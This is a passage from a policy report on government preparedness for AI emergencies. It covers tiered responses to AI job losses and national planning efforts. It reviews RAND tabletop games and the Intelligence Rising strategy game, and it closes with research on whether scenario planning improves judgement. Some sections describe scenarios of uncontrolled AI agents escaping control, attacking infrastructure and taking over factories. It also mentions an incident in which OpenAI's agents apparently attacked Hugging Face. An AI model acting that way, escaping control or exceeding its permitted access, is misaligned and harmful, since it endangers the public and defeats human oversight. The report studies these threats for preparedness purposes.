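The agreement between rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules overlap. Any capability that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm test in a scenario also passes the no-regret test there, and the worst-case test is the load-bearing test applied only to the most severe scenarios. The rankings were therefore likely to be somewhat similar whatever the raters thought.

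The ranking weights the scenarios equally, so it also depends on which scenarios were chosen. All of them fitted at least two of the British government's five futures for 2030, but they fitted Take-Off much better than Slow Burn. A department that expects slow progress would therefore have reason to give the results less weight.

The pilot doesn't show when a government should invest in a capability, or whether it already has it. But two of its recommendations need so few resources that the case for them hardly depends on the ratings. Governments can name a lead institution for each class of crisis, and they can check whether officials have working contacts at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. Incident reports make both steps more urgent, because a report is of little use to an office that cannot act on it. California's reporting law has applied since January 2026, and New York's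 will apply from January 2027.

### Job losses

Job losses from AI would probably build up over months or years, so the event in the plan can be a change in published statistics. Officials can prepare measures in tiers and add a tier as the disruption grows. Anthropic took this approach in October 2025, when it grouped possible labour-market measures by the size of the disruption. The ministry's version might look like this:

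| Disruption | Sign | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Employment falls in a few office occupations | Courses and job placement for those occupations |
| Moderate | National unemployment rises by at least half a percentage point | Longer unemployment benefits and temporary wage top-ups |
| Large | Unemployment rises by more than three points, or wages fall across most occupations | Income payments to most households, with a new tax to fund them |

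The third tier takes the longest to set up, so officials should draft its tax law and build its payment system before they know whether they will need them.

Fiscal support can also start automatically when an economic indicator crosses a preset threshold. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government send payments to households once the three-month average unemployment rate was at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. A rule like this avoids a long argument in parliament while people are losing their jobs. It also doesn't require anyone to show that AI caused the losses, which might take economists years.

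Automatic responses are safer for job losses than for the escaped model. Unemployment figures are public and hard for a company to fake, and a false alarm does little damage because the money goes mostly to people who can use it. The larger risk is the cost. In a workforce of 30 million, each extra percentage point of unemployment puts 300,000 more people out of work, and paying each of them £1,000 a month costs £3.6 billion a year. A five-point rise would cost £18 billion a year, possibly while income tax receipts were falling. Parliament should therefore decide in advance where the money will come from.

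The first job losses from AI might barely change the national unemployment rate. If 60,000 clerks and translators lost their jobs, the rate would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, and by less if some of them retired early or took worse-paid work. The ministry's first tier therefore needs figures for individual occupations.

Payments that end after six months may be enough after an ordinary recession, because employers tend to hire again, but jobs lost to automation may never return. It would be better to link the end of support to whether displaced workers have found work, and to have parliament vote regularly on whether to continue the scheme so that it doesn't become permanent by accident.

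### What governments had in place by late 2026

The National Capabilities Assessment is a regular internal review of how prepared the British government is for its reasonable worst-case scenarios, but it was not designed around AI. According to the Cabinet Office, the 2026 round covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities, and a dedicated team challenged the findings for the first time. Mengesha and colleagues see the assessment as the only current route to British preparedness for a sudden AI emergency. They also note that no body is responsible for working out which AI capabilities the departments collectively need.

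The US Congress has told the defence department to prepare for AGI. The annual defence law passed in December 2025 requires the department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast the path of advanced AI, assess what rivals are doing, and write a policy for adopting such systems and managing their risks. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, and the committee ends in December 2027.

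Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before it reports. The department had to set it up by 1 April 2026. By 30 June there was no public sign that it had, though the law doesn't require an announcement. Even a good report might not be a contingency plan, since Congress asked for policy and analysis but not for an account of who would do what in a particular emergency.

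The Federation of American Scientists wrote in January that the US government had not yet developed robust contingency plans for systemic risks from future AI. In October President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI strategy. It has 120 days to report on AI risks and other matters, and its reported charter includes whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that one of the force's vice chairs has said it is also looking for ways to verify companies' safety claims independently. Its findings should arrive around the same time as the defence committee's report, so the United States will probably still be deciding what its plans should cover when 2027 begins.

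Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a one-day workshop on AI and national security in March 2025. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered five scenarios, from stalled progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. The workshop's main recommendation, which no government department has to follow, was to start preparing for the full range, including AGI within five years.

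Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately planning for cases in which an AI disrupts banks, telecommunications or power supplies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays a report by Axios.

None of these efforts is an adopted government plan for who would find an escaped model, who would take charge and what they could order. Governments may have secret plans, as they do for war, but a secret plan for the Friday-night escape would depend on cloud companies, hospitals and foreign officials who had never seen their part in it.

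## Rehearsing AI crises in tabletop games

Cloud companies, hospitals and foreign officials could learn their parts in an emergency plan by rehearsing it, for example in a tabletop game. Players in these games take official roles and discuss how to respond to an invented crisis. But governments have few AI emergency plans to rehearse, so designers use most AI crisis games to find out what a plan would need to contain.

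### How a two-hour game runs

RAND has run dozens of these games since spring 2025 in a series called Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, a version of RAND's older "Day After" method. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without preparation. They usually play the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president in an emergency, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that anything the briefing leaves out is the same as today.

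1. An expert briefs the players with invented intelligence reports and news, and answers questions.
2. The players discuss what the government should try to achieve, consider options from their fictional staff, and advise the president.
3. The expert describes a second stage, usually a worse one, and the players advise the president again.
4. The facilitator asks what they would now change about their first advice. In some games, the players also discuss what somebody should have prepared before the crisis.

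Notetakers record the judgements players struggled to make, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the plans they wished somebody had written. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

The format is easy enough to repeat with many different groups. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 games and more than 1,400 player hours in its first year or so. For two-hour games, that works out to 13 or 14 players each, so every player could speak for about nine minutes even if nobody gave a briefing. In that time, a Treasury official could point out that closing a data centre might stop card payments, but could not work out how to keep them going.

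RAND writes both stages of the game in advance, so players find out what they would want to do in a crisis, but not whether it would work.

### The Infinite Potential series

RAND began by reporting on single scenarios and later combined more games by theme.

| Subject | Games | When | What players faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | By October 2025 | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, then an American company claims to have it |
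| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | A cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 | China acquires a powerful AI for cyber operations |
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and two about energy |
| Economic disruption | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Two scenarios, Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society |
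| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Games held in Europe or set there |
| Societal warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | China exploits American anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure |

Adding these counts together would count some games twice, because they appear in more than one report. The Business and Civil Society scenario, for example, is in both RAND's loss-of-control report and its *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*. RAND's European report probably overlaps with the loss-of-control report too, since one of the five loss-of-control scenarios is called European Energy.

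In nearly every economic game, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. They also expected income tax revenue to shrink just as the government needed to spend more. RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising in advance emergency payments that start when job losses cross a threshold. These payments would resemble the automatic support that Claudia Sahm proposed for ordinary recessions.

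RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes players who could not tell protest from foreign influence quickly enough to respond. They noticed that state and local officials might be the first to face a foreign influence campaign, without clear communication with federal agencies. The report also says players "found" that hostile propaganda succeeds because its audience already distrusts the government and AI companies. But the game had no audience to persuade, so this is either the players' opinion or a premise of the scenario.

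### Two crises, from event to decision

In the first stage of Robot Insurgency, somebody has attacked vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped human control, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks, which the government could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

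Players also looked for steps worth taking whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Smith and colleagues call these no-regret options. The label suits strengthening defences better than isolating data centres, which could cut off hospitals that depend on them. The players said they did not know what side effects their emergency measures would have.

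A week later in the story, investigators confirm that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knows their motives. Players wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In one run, players noted that the agents had probably compromised the networks the government would need to organise its response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines, since some might be needed for the recovery.

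The players lacked:

- a fast way to trace an AI agent to its owner
- a list of the infrastructure it was most urgent to unplug
- arrangements with companies to shut down selected machines instead of all of them
- backups for services such as finance, food and health care
- a private channel to Chinese officials for discussing a rogue AI

Their concern about tracing an attack seems justified, since OpenAI took four days to link its own agents to the publicly disclosed attack on Hugging Face. That could have been too long if a military response had depended on identifying the source.

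According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's six runs of Cyber Surprise, the scenario begins when American spies learn that China has an AI system called LING MAO that can find and repair weaknesses in software. As China starts using it, the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies, and disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China but doesn't prove its involvement.

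Many players responded aggressively, arguing for sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some suggested intelligence operations to acquire the model. They made these proposals without reliable information about what LING MAO could do, how far comparable American systems had progressed, or who had launched the attacks. They also had no prepared plans for protecting infrastructure, limiting the economic damage or coordinating with allies.

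This is a useful warning about how officials might behave, but the scenario encourages that behaviour. The first briefing gives players something valuable that they are about to lose, so it is unsurprising that several reasoned in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms. RAND could test how much the briefing mattered by running the game with the same attacks but with American access intact.

### Strategy games with live opponents

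Nobody plays China or the rogue AI in the standard Day After game, so no opponent can exploit a mistake. Strategy games add opponents. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), game designer Yuna Wong describes one in which players running the US defence department must balance their resources while rival teams plan against them. Wong thinks a good game leads people to ideas they had not thought of. That is hard to do with a written scenario if its author and readers share the same blind spots.

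The best-documented AI strategy game is Intelligence Rising. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox) describes an early version, intended to train people who work on AI and to explore possible futures. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

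Four teams play two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. In each turn, each team invents two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams commit to their choices before seeing the others', and can keep some secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, taking account of each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

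Companies raced each other in most games. They often told governments that safety mattered but gave it low priority in their own research. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from completing its AI. Teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one of them then secretly broke the agreement.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that AI races are destabilising and that good outcomes almost always require cooperation between rivals. They think the best chance of a good outcome comes from spending years building trust, then agreeing treaties with strict verification. Even when every team kept an agreement, the facilitator typically rolled a die to help decide how the game ended, because nobody knows whether advanced AI can be made safe.

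Some of these results come directly from the rules. The designers say they built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and they report that companies outpaced governments in most games. They also conclude that nationalising AI companies is harder in the United States than in China, but the rules required American teams to pass extra checks first. These assumptions may be realistic, but the games cannot confirm them. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) overstated the evidence when it reported that the project "validates" alarm about runaway competition.

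The players' choices are more informative where the rules left them free. Governments in the game could have acted early but mostly didn't, and teams broke their agreements though no rule required it. But a player who breaks a treaty in an afternoon's game loses nothing afterwards, whereas a real government would have to deal with the same rivals for decades. The game may therefore make cheating look more tempting than it is.

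*Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes RAND's own strategy game, which focuses on relations between states. Players act as national leaders who develop AGI and bring it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. Tsunami gives more attention to how countries live with the most powerful AI than Intelligence Rising does, since that game usually stops at about the point when somebody completes it. A Day After game would probably be more useful to a ministry worried about the next crisis, and a game in which players can break a treaty would probably be more useful to a ministry drafting one.

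### Exercises inside AI companies

Axios revealed the AI companies' private planning for a catastrophe on 9 October 2026, in a report reprinted in full in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). The companies' executives think a cyberattack is the most likely cause. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss "a range of potential scenarios" and said it did not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The companies have not published how many exercises they ran, who took part or what they changed afterwards, so their exercises are much harder to judge than RAND's.

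Much of the planning concerns politics. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI. The companies are trying to educate members of Congress and want to shape the laws that politicians turn to after the first disaster. This may help the companies and might even improve the laws, but it does not help anyone find an escaped model. If a government has no plan of its own when a disaster happens, the only detailed proposals available could be from the industry that caused it.

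### Whether the games reveal gaps

The RAND reports reasonably support the modest claim that the games reveal gaps in preparation. Players repeatedly asked for things that no government appears to have ready, such as a way to trace AI agents quickly. Some gaps, such as the conflict between deterring China and needing its help, are easy to miss when one department plans alone.

However, players can only report the gaps they perceive. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency games, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. They may have useful ideas about AI, but they would not know whether the government already has a secret channel to Beijing. The societal warfare games also included law students. If the ministry ran such a game, it should ask the departments concerned which of the reported gaps they have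 already filled.

The designers deliberately invited a wide range of people. Smith and colleagues argue that AGI's effects are so varied and uncertain that different kinds of experience help to identify what might be needed. That is a good reason to invite a mixed group when the aim is to collect ideas, but such a group makes the games a poor guide to how a real cabinet would decide.

Players in several scenarios wanted better information about AI. In Two Moonshots they wanted to check the technical claims of China and the American company. In Shenk, Chessen and colleagues' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), the proposed capabilities include better early warning of disease outbreaks. These requests might show that governments most need information, or they might reflect how people design games, since withholding facts is an easy way to make a discussion tense.

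RAND could separate these explanations by giving players the missing information and seeing whether they choose differently. Smith and colleagues plan similar new runs in which players can trace the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. They also intend to have players criticise draft plans. These tests would be more useful than repeating the original game because they could show which missing capability affects the decision most.

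The new runs would still need comparison groups. *Wargaming AGI Development*, a forum post, describes military games in which one group fights with current capabilities and another with new ones. RAND's published methods do not include such a comparison. The designers also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, which probably improved the later games but made them harder to compare with the earlier ones.

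A fair comparison would also need many games, because a group that gives joint advice provides only one result. Suppose four groups can trace the attack quickly and four cannot, and three of the first four avoid threatening China but only one of the others does. If tracing made no difference and four of the eight groups were going to avoid threats anyway, a split at least this favourable would occur by chance about 24% of the time. A split of four to none would occur by chance only 1.4% of the time, but few real effects are that strong.

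Intelligence Rising has weaker records. Facilitators completed a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. The three main facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper, partly from memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They argue that expert players made the stories more realistic, and at least 39 games included experts. But five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already worry about AI. The paper's list of groups that arranged the other games has no category for governments.

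### Whether players change their minds

A game that reveals no new gap could still be valuable if it corrected officials' beliefs, but there is little evidence so far that games do this. The review of Intelligence Rising describes a separate evaluation of the game's effect on players as forthcoming. The RAND facilitator asks players to reconsider their first advice after a second briefing that tells them more about the crisis, so players who change course may be responding to the new facts, without any lasting change in their beliefs about AI.

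The designers of Intelligence Rising say in their 2024 preprint that they became much more worried about AI races, and more willing to accept China "winning" one if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. But they ran these games over four years that included the release of ChatGPT, so the games may not have been the main reason their views changed.

Players' existing beliefs seem to affect what they recommend. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a game in which all players received the same briefing. Those who worried most about falling behind China recommended countering Chinese progress or speeding up American AI. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Ministers using the results of such a game therefore need to know who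 took part.

Designers could measure a change in beliefs by asking players the same questions before the game, after it and three months later. Even a lasting change might not be an improvement. One stated purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its designers could count greater worry as a success even if it came only from a vivid story. A better test would use questions with known answers, such as which department can order a cloud company to disconnect a customer.

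### Whether playing improves later performance

Girven says the aim of Infinite Potential is "not prediction but preparedness" and describes the games as a way to rehearse a response before a crisis. None of these reports shows that former players handle a later crisis, or even a second exercise, better. Testing this would require tracking players over time, but RAND has mostly sought new groups to collect more ideas. Health and disaster agencies have studied their own exercises for longer, and their evidence appears later in this report.

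A two-hour game also gives players little practice in the work they would do in an emergency. In the escaped-model case, a duty lawyer must find the right legal power and draft an order, and an engineer must identify the right computers. In a Day After game, a player can tell the president to isolate a data centre without anyone attempting it. A ministry that wanted to improve performance would have to put its real duty officers in their own roles, give them the actual plan and telephone list, and time how long an order takes to reach the cloud company. It could then fix whatever went wrong and repeat the exercise.

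### What became of the recommendations

Governments have since taken or considered steps similar to those players wanted. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is close to the private channel players wanted in all four Robot Insurgency games. The kill-switch bills in Congress resemble the shutdown arrangements players wanted. After its economic games, RAND also recommended independent checks on AI companies, an idea the Super Intelligence Force is considering.

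No official appears to have credited a game with any of these steps, and many other people had proposed similar measures. Current officials played Robot Insurgency, so the idea of a channel could have reached the government that way. But Washington announced the channel about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that attack seems more likely than the game to have influenced the decision.

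## Do scenarios improve judgement and results? Experiments and company studies

Researchers have run experiments on written scenarios since at least 1993, but not many. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) report finding only three that tested whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all of them with students. They then ran three studies with experts on freight transport. These studies and other researchers' work suggest that scenarios change what people believe and choose, though not always for the better.

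### Confidence and the width of a forecast

Overconfident forecasters give ranges that are too narrow. If an official gives 20 ranges and is 90% sure of each, about 18 should contain the right figure. If only ten do, the official was overconfident. Supporters of scenarios hope that imagining several futures will correct overconfidence.

Schoemaker reported encouraging results in *Multiple scenario development* (1993). MBA students chose strategic issues, such as a firm's market share or profit margin, and gave a best estimate and a range for each. They widened their ranges after working with scenarios. But the experiment had no control group, so some students might have widened them anyway when they answered a second time.

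By contrast, in a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology undergraduates forecast things like Chicago's murder rate and the world's population 50 years ahead. Those who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

Phadnis and colleagues think the difference may come from the control group or from how familiar the students were with the subject. The two experiments also measured different things. A manager can give a wider range for a firm's market share and still feel more confident in the middle figure.

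Neither result shows that scenarios make forecasts more accurate. A wider range is an improvement only if the old one was too narrow, and researchers have to wait for events to find that out, until the 2040s in the case of the 50-year forecasts.

In a study at an American port, the transport experts judged 15 possible infrastructure investments a few days before a workshop and again after discussing several scenarios there. They changed 198 of their 285 answers, but their average confidence barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%, because some became surer and others less sure. This study had no control group either, so it is unclear how many answers would have changed without the scenarios.

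### Why a detailed story seems likely

An added event can never make a story more probable, as the earlier example of a 20-event path illustrated. For any two events A and B:

- P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A), which cannot be greater than P(A)

People often judge a combination of events to be likelier than one of those events, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983 as the conjunction fallacy. In a talk reported in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023), Andrew Parker, a behavioural scientist at RAND, says that a hot, urbanised future may feel more real, and therefore more likely, than a hot future or an urbanised future.

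A scenario can still give readers reason to raise an estimate. If an official had never considered that AI might speed up AI research, a story showing how this could happen might justify raising the estimated chance of fast progress from 20% to 30%. But the full story, with a named company, a date and a foreign spy, must be less likely than 30%.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a related problem in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, he asked political experts how likely Canada was to break up. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes at first added up to 100%, as they should. When Tetlock split the outcomes into many more specific ones, combining separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony,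 the probabilities added up to 158% on average.

Tetlock divided his experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds, and "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Foxes are usually better forecasters, but in this exercise their probabilities added up to 209%. When they adjusted them to total 100%, they did not return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

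Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% doesn't remove the distortion, as an invented example shows. An official gives mass job losses by 2035 a 20% chance and the alternative 80%. A facilitator then describes four specific ways mass job losses could happen, and the official gives each one 10%. The total is 40% + 80% = 120%. Dividing everything by 1.2 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of mass job losses is now 33%, up from 20% only because the facilitator split that outcome and not the other.

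Tetlock also ran an exercise on Japan's economy. Econlib (2006) reports that the exercises led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. That is weaker evidence of bad judgement than probabilities that add up to 158%, which are wrong whatever happens. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so an expert who gave Canada's break-up a high probability may have been unlucky.

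Scenario planners could reply that nobody should assign probabilities to scenarios, and the British government's AI scenarios have none. Leaving them out avoids impossible totals, but readers may still think a vivid future is likely. Parker warns that a set of scenarios can also make rare cases seem as likely as common ones.

### How the same change can help or harm

A scenario that widens a forecast also raises the probability given to the outcomes it adds. Suppose an official is 90% sure that unemployment in 2035 will be between 3% and 6%, and gives a 5% chance to anything higher. After reading a scenario about mass job losses, the official extends the range to 9%. The official must now give unemployment above 6% a higher probability, perhaps 20%.

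The scenario has corrected the official's overconfidence if unemployment has risen above the top of similar forecast ranges about a fifth of the time, but it has made the forecast worse if 5% was about right. The official would probably find the story equally convincing either way.

Schoemaker suggests that scenarios work by using some biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract others, such as overconfidence. But nothing in the method ensures that the opposing biases are equally strong. Scenarios may have brought overconfident MBA students closer to the truth, but they seem to have led Tetlock's foxes, who were already open to unlikely outcomes, to give those outcomes too much weight.

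The danger also depends on how the ministry uses the scenarios. A team looking for gaps in an emergency plan loses little if it takes an unlikely escape too seriously for an afternoon, but a team dividing a budget could waste millions by making the same mistake. The budget team could write down its probabilities before reading any scenarios and explain every later change. If the only reason for a change is that the story was vivid, the team should go back to its first estimate.

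### What people choose after using scenarios

Scenarios may make people less sensitive to how a choice is worded. An official might approve a retraining scheme when told that it keeps 6,000 of 10,000 clerks in work, but reject the same scheme when told that 4,000 of them lose their jobs. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested this framing bias with 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced it.

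The students' decision quality also improved more than it did with traditional planning tools, although Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students reported this themselves. The students may have been right, but people can also feel better about a decision because they spent longer on it.

The transport experts tended to favour investments that suited whichever scenario they had read. After working with a single scenario, the experts at the port changed 288 of 404 judgements, becoming more favourable in 47% of those changes and less favourable in 53%. For investments that their group considered useful in that scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable. For those it considered wasteful, 69% were unfavourable.

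These differences of about 16 percentage points are moderate, and the study's design may exaggerate them. The researchers used the experts' votes at the workshop to decide which investments were useful. An expert who came to like a rail line for any reason would probably have voted for it and judged it more favourably afterwards.

Even so, the result gives ministries a reason not to rely on one scenario. Officials who read only about fast AI progress will probably become keener on the emergency programme, however likely fast progress really is. The Department of Health and Social Care may have skewed its staff's judgement in this way by using only the three scenarios with more capable AI.

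Experts who were certain before reading a scenario changed the smallest share of their judgements, 37% compared with 71% among all the experts. Some may have ignored a scenario that contradicted them, while others may have read one that agreed with them and could not become more certain. If certain experts do ignore scenarios that contradict them, the officials who most need to reconsider would benefit least from a scenario.

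Another workshop, at a federal transport agency, tested whether considering several scenarios makes people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies. The least flexible was to commit to particular projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money for that type of infrastructure.

| Strategy | Share of choices before | Share after several scenarios |
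|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This is useful evidence for a ministry that wants to start small and expand later, because flexibility makes that possible. But half the choices were still for the least flexible strategy. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought American infrastructure was in such poor condition that work had to start at once.

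The experts may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. They had just spent a day hearing that the future was uncertain, and the questionnaire drew attention to how flexible each strategy was. They also risked nothing by choosing flexibility because they were not accountable for their recommendations, whereas a minister who keeps money uncommitted may have to explain the delay to parliament.

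*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports the experiment that most closely resembles the ministry's choice. Participants had to recommend a policy for managing a fishery that met both economic and environmental goals. They explored the options on a computer dashboard, which the researchers randomly set to show each participant either scenarios without likelihoods or forecasts with likelihoods.

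According to Parker, who helped run the experiment, there were 79 possible policy combinations. Participants could explore 18 that had relatively high average results, and five of those were also robust, meaning they did well across a wide range of futures. The two groups found options with high average results equally often, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose a robust one. This seems to be largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. Members of the forecast group were more likely to say they had imagined a single future and planned for it.

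Random assignment makes the fishery experiment stronger evidence than the transport workshops, but its participants gave up unusually little by choosing a robust option, because all five also had high average results. A robust AI policy may require giving up more. The experiment also doesn't show whether people who use scenarios would give up too much elsewhere for a small gain in the worst case, as the maximin rule does.

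*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Columbia University's description of the project, says earlier research suggested that scenarios help people design additional and adaptive options. The experiment also failed to support this common claim, since both groups explored the options in much the same way and differed only in what they chose. Lempert has a stake in scenario methods, so it would help if researchers without one repeated the test.

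A workshop's results can depend on what participants hear before they start. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduate students. Some participants first received real but one-sided views of the business environment, which could dramatically change how they saw the future and what scenarios they wrote. If the ministry opened its workshop with a talk by an AI company, the scenarios might mostly reflect the speaker's views. It could check by giving two groups different opening talks and comparing their scenarios.

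Group discussion can also reduce the number of ideas, because people discussing someone else's idea are not producing their own. Parker recommends that participants first write down ideas alone and then discuss the combined list.

### Shell and the oil shock

Businesses adopted scenarios mainly because of their reported success at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which began using them in the late 1960s. According to Pierre Wack, who led much of the work, Shell's managers had expected oil to remain cheap and plentiful. In 1972 his team presented scenarios in which oil-producing countries, already earning more than they could usefully spend, limited production and prices rose sharply. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies during a war in the Middle East, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Shell's managers had already considered such a situation, which Wack said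 helped them respond.

The story attracted wide attention. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, said they used scenario planning.

The evidence that scenarios made the difference is weak. Wack produced the scenarios, so he was judging his own work. He also acknowledged that, at first, no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on them. *Scenario planning*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, suggests that the approach may have had more impact outside Shell than within it, because many other firms and consultancies adopted it.

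Shell might also have done well because of its suppliers, refineries or managers. A convincing test would compare Shell with similar oil companies that did not use scenarios and examine which decisions each one changed before October 1973. A faster response after the shock would be weaker evidence, since every company then knew that prices had risen.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a similar case at the delivery company UPS. A scenario called Brave New World, which described a deregulated, globalised market very different from the one UPS faced in 2001, led managers to invest in retail locations. This at least links a scenario to a particular decision, but it does not show that the decision was good or that UPS would have stayed out of retail without the scenario.

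Stories like these are also a biased sample. If oil had stayed cheap, few business schools would teach the Shell scenarios, even if preparing for a shock had been just as sensible. Companies that prepared for events that never happened have little reason to publicise it. Schoemaker himself has called the evidence that scenario planning is useful "anecdotal".

### Comparing companies

Studies of many companies don't rely on one famous success, but they have other weaknesses. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis published two exploratory studies of whether scenario planning affects performance. According to Phadnis and colleagues' summary, firms that used scenarios grew faster, earned higher returns on capital and were more profitable.

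The profits may have led to the planning. A successful firm can afford a planning department and give its managers time to discuss the long term, while a struggling firm may dismiss its planners. Phadnis and colleagues note that the design of the 2001 research cannot rule out this reverse causation. Good management could also produce both the planning and the profits.

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) dealt with part of this problem by comparing companies' preparedness for the future in 2008 with their performance in 2015. Better-prepared companies tended to perform better. The later profits cannot have paid for the earlier planning, but companies that were already well run in 2008 would probably have had both better planning and better results later. The measure of preparedness also covered more than scenarios, so the result does not show what scenarios added.

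Survivorship can also distort these comparisons, because companies that still exist are usually easier to study. Suppose that scenarios encourage bolder bets, so more of the firms that use them succeed spectacularly and more of them fail. A study that included only surviving firms would leave out the failures and so overstate the benefit of scenarios.

| Firms | After ten years | Average value of survivors | Average value of all 50 |
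|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario users | 10 worth 250, 25 worth 110, 15 bankrupt | 150 | 105 |
| Others | 45 worth 125, 5 bankrupt | 125 | 112.5 |

A researcher who surveyed only the surviving firms would conclude that scenarios raised a firm's value by a fifth, although the average scenario user did worse. If scenarios instead make firms more cautious, the bias would hide some of the benefit. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing their sample at the start and including the firms that later fail.

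Many studies also rely on participants' own accounts of whether planning helped. Managers who have spent several days on an exercise, or paid a consultant to run it, have a reason to think well of it. They can still reliably report some effects, such as two departments getting to know each other at a workshop, but probably not whether the workshop raised profits.

Government agencies are harder to compare than companies because they don't have profits and often have no close equivalent. J. Peter Scoblic, who with Tetlock proposed linking scenarios to forecasting questions, has studied the US Coast Guard. The service began a large scenario exercise in the late 1990s and has repeated the process since. The case is useful because years of practice may have quite different effects from the single day's use that Phadnis and colleagues tested.

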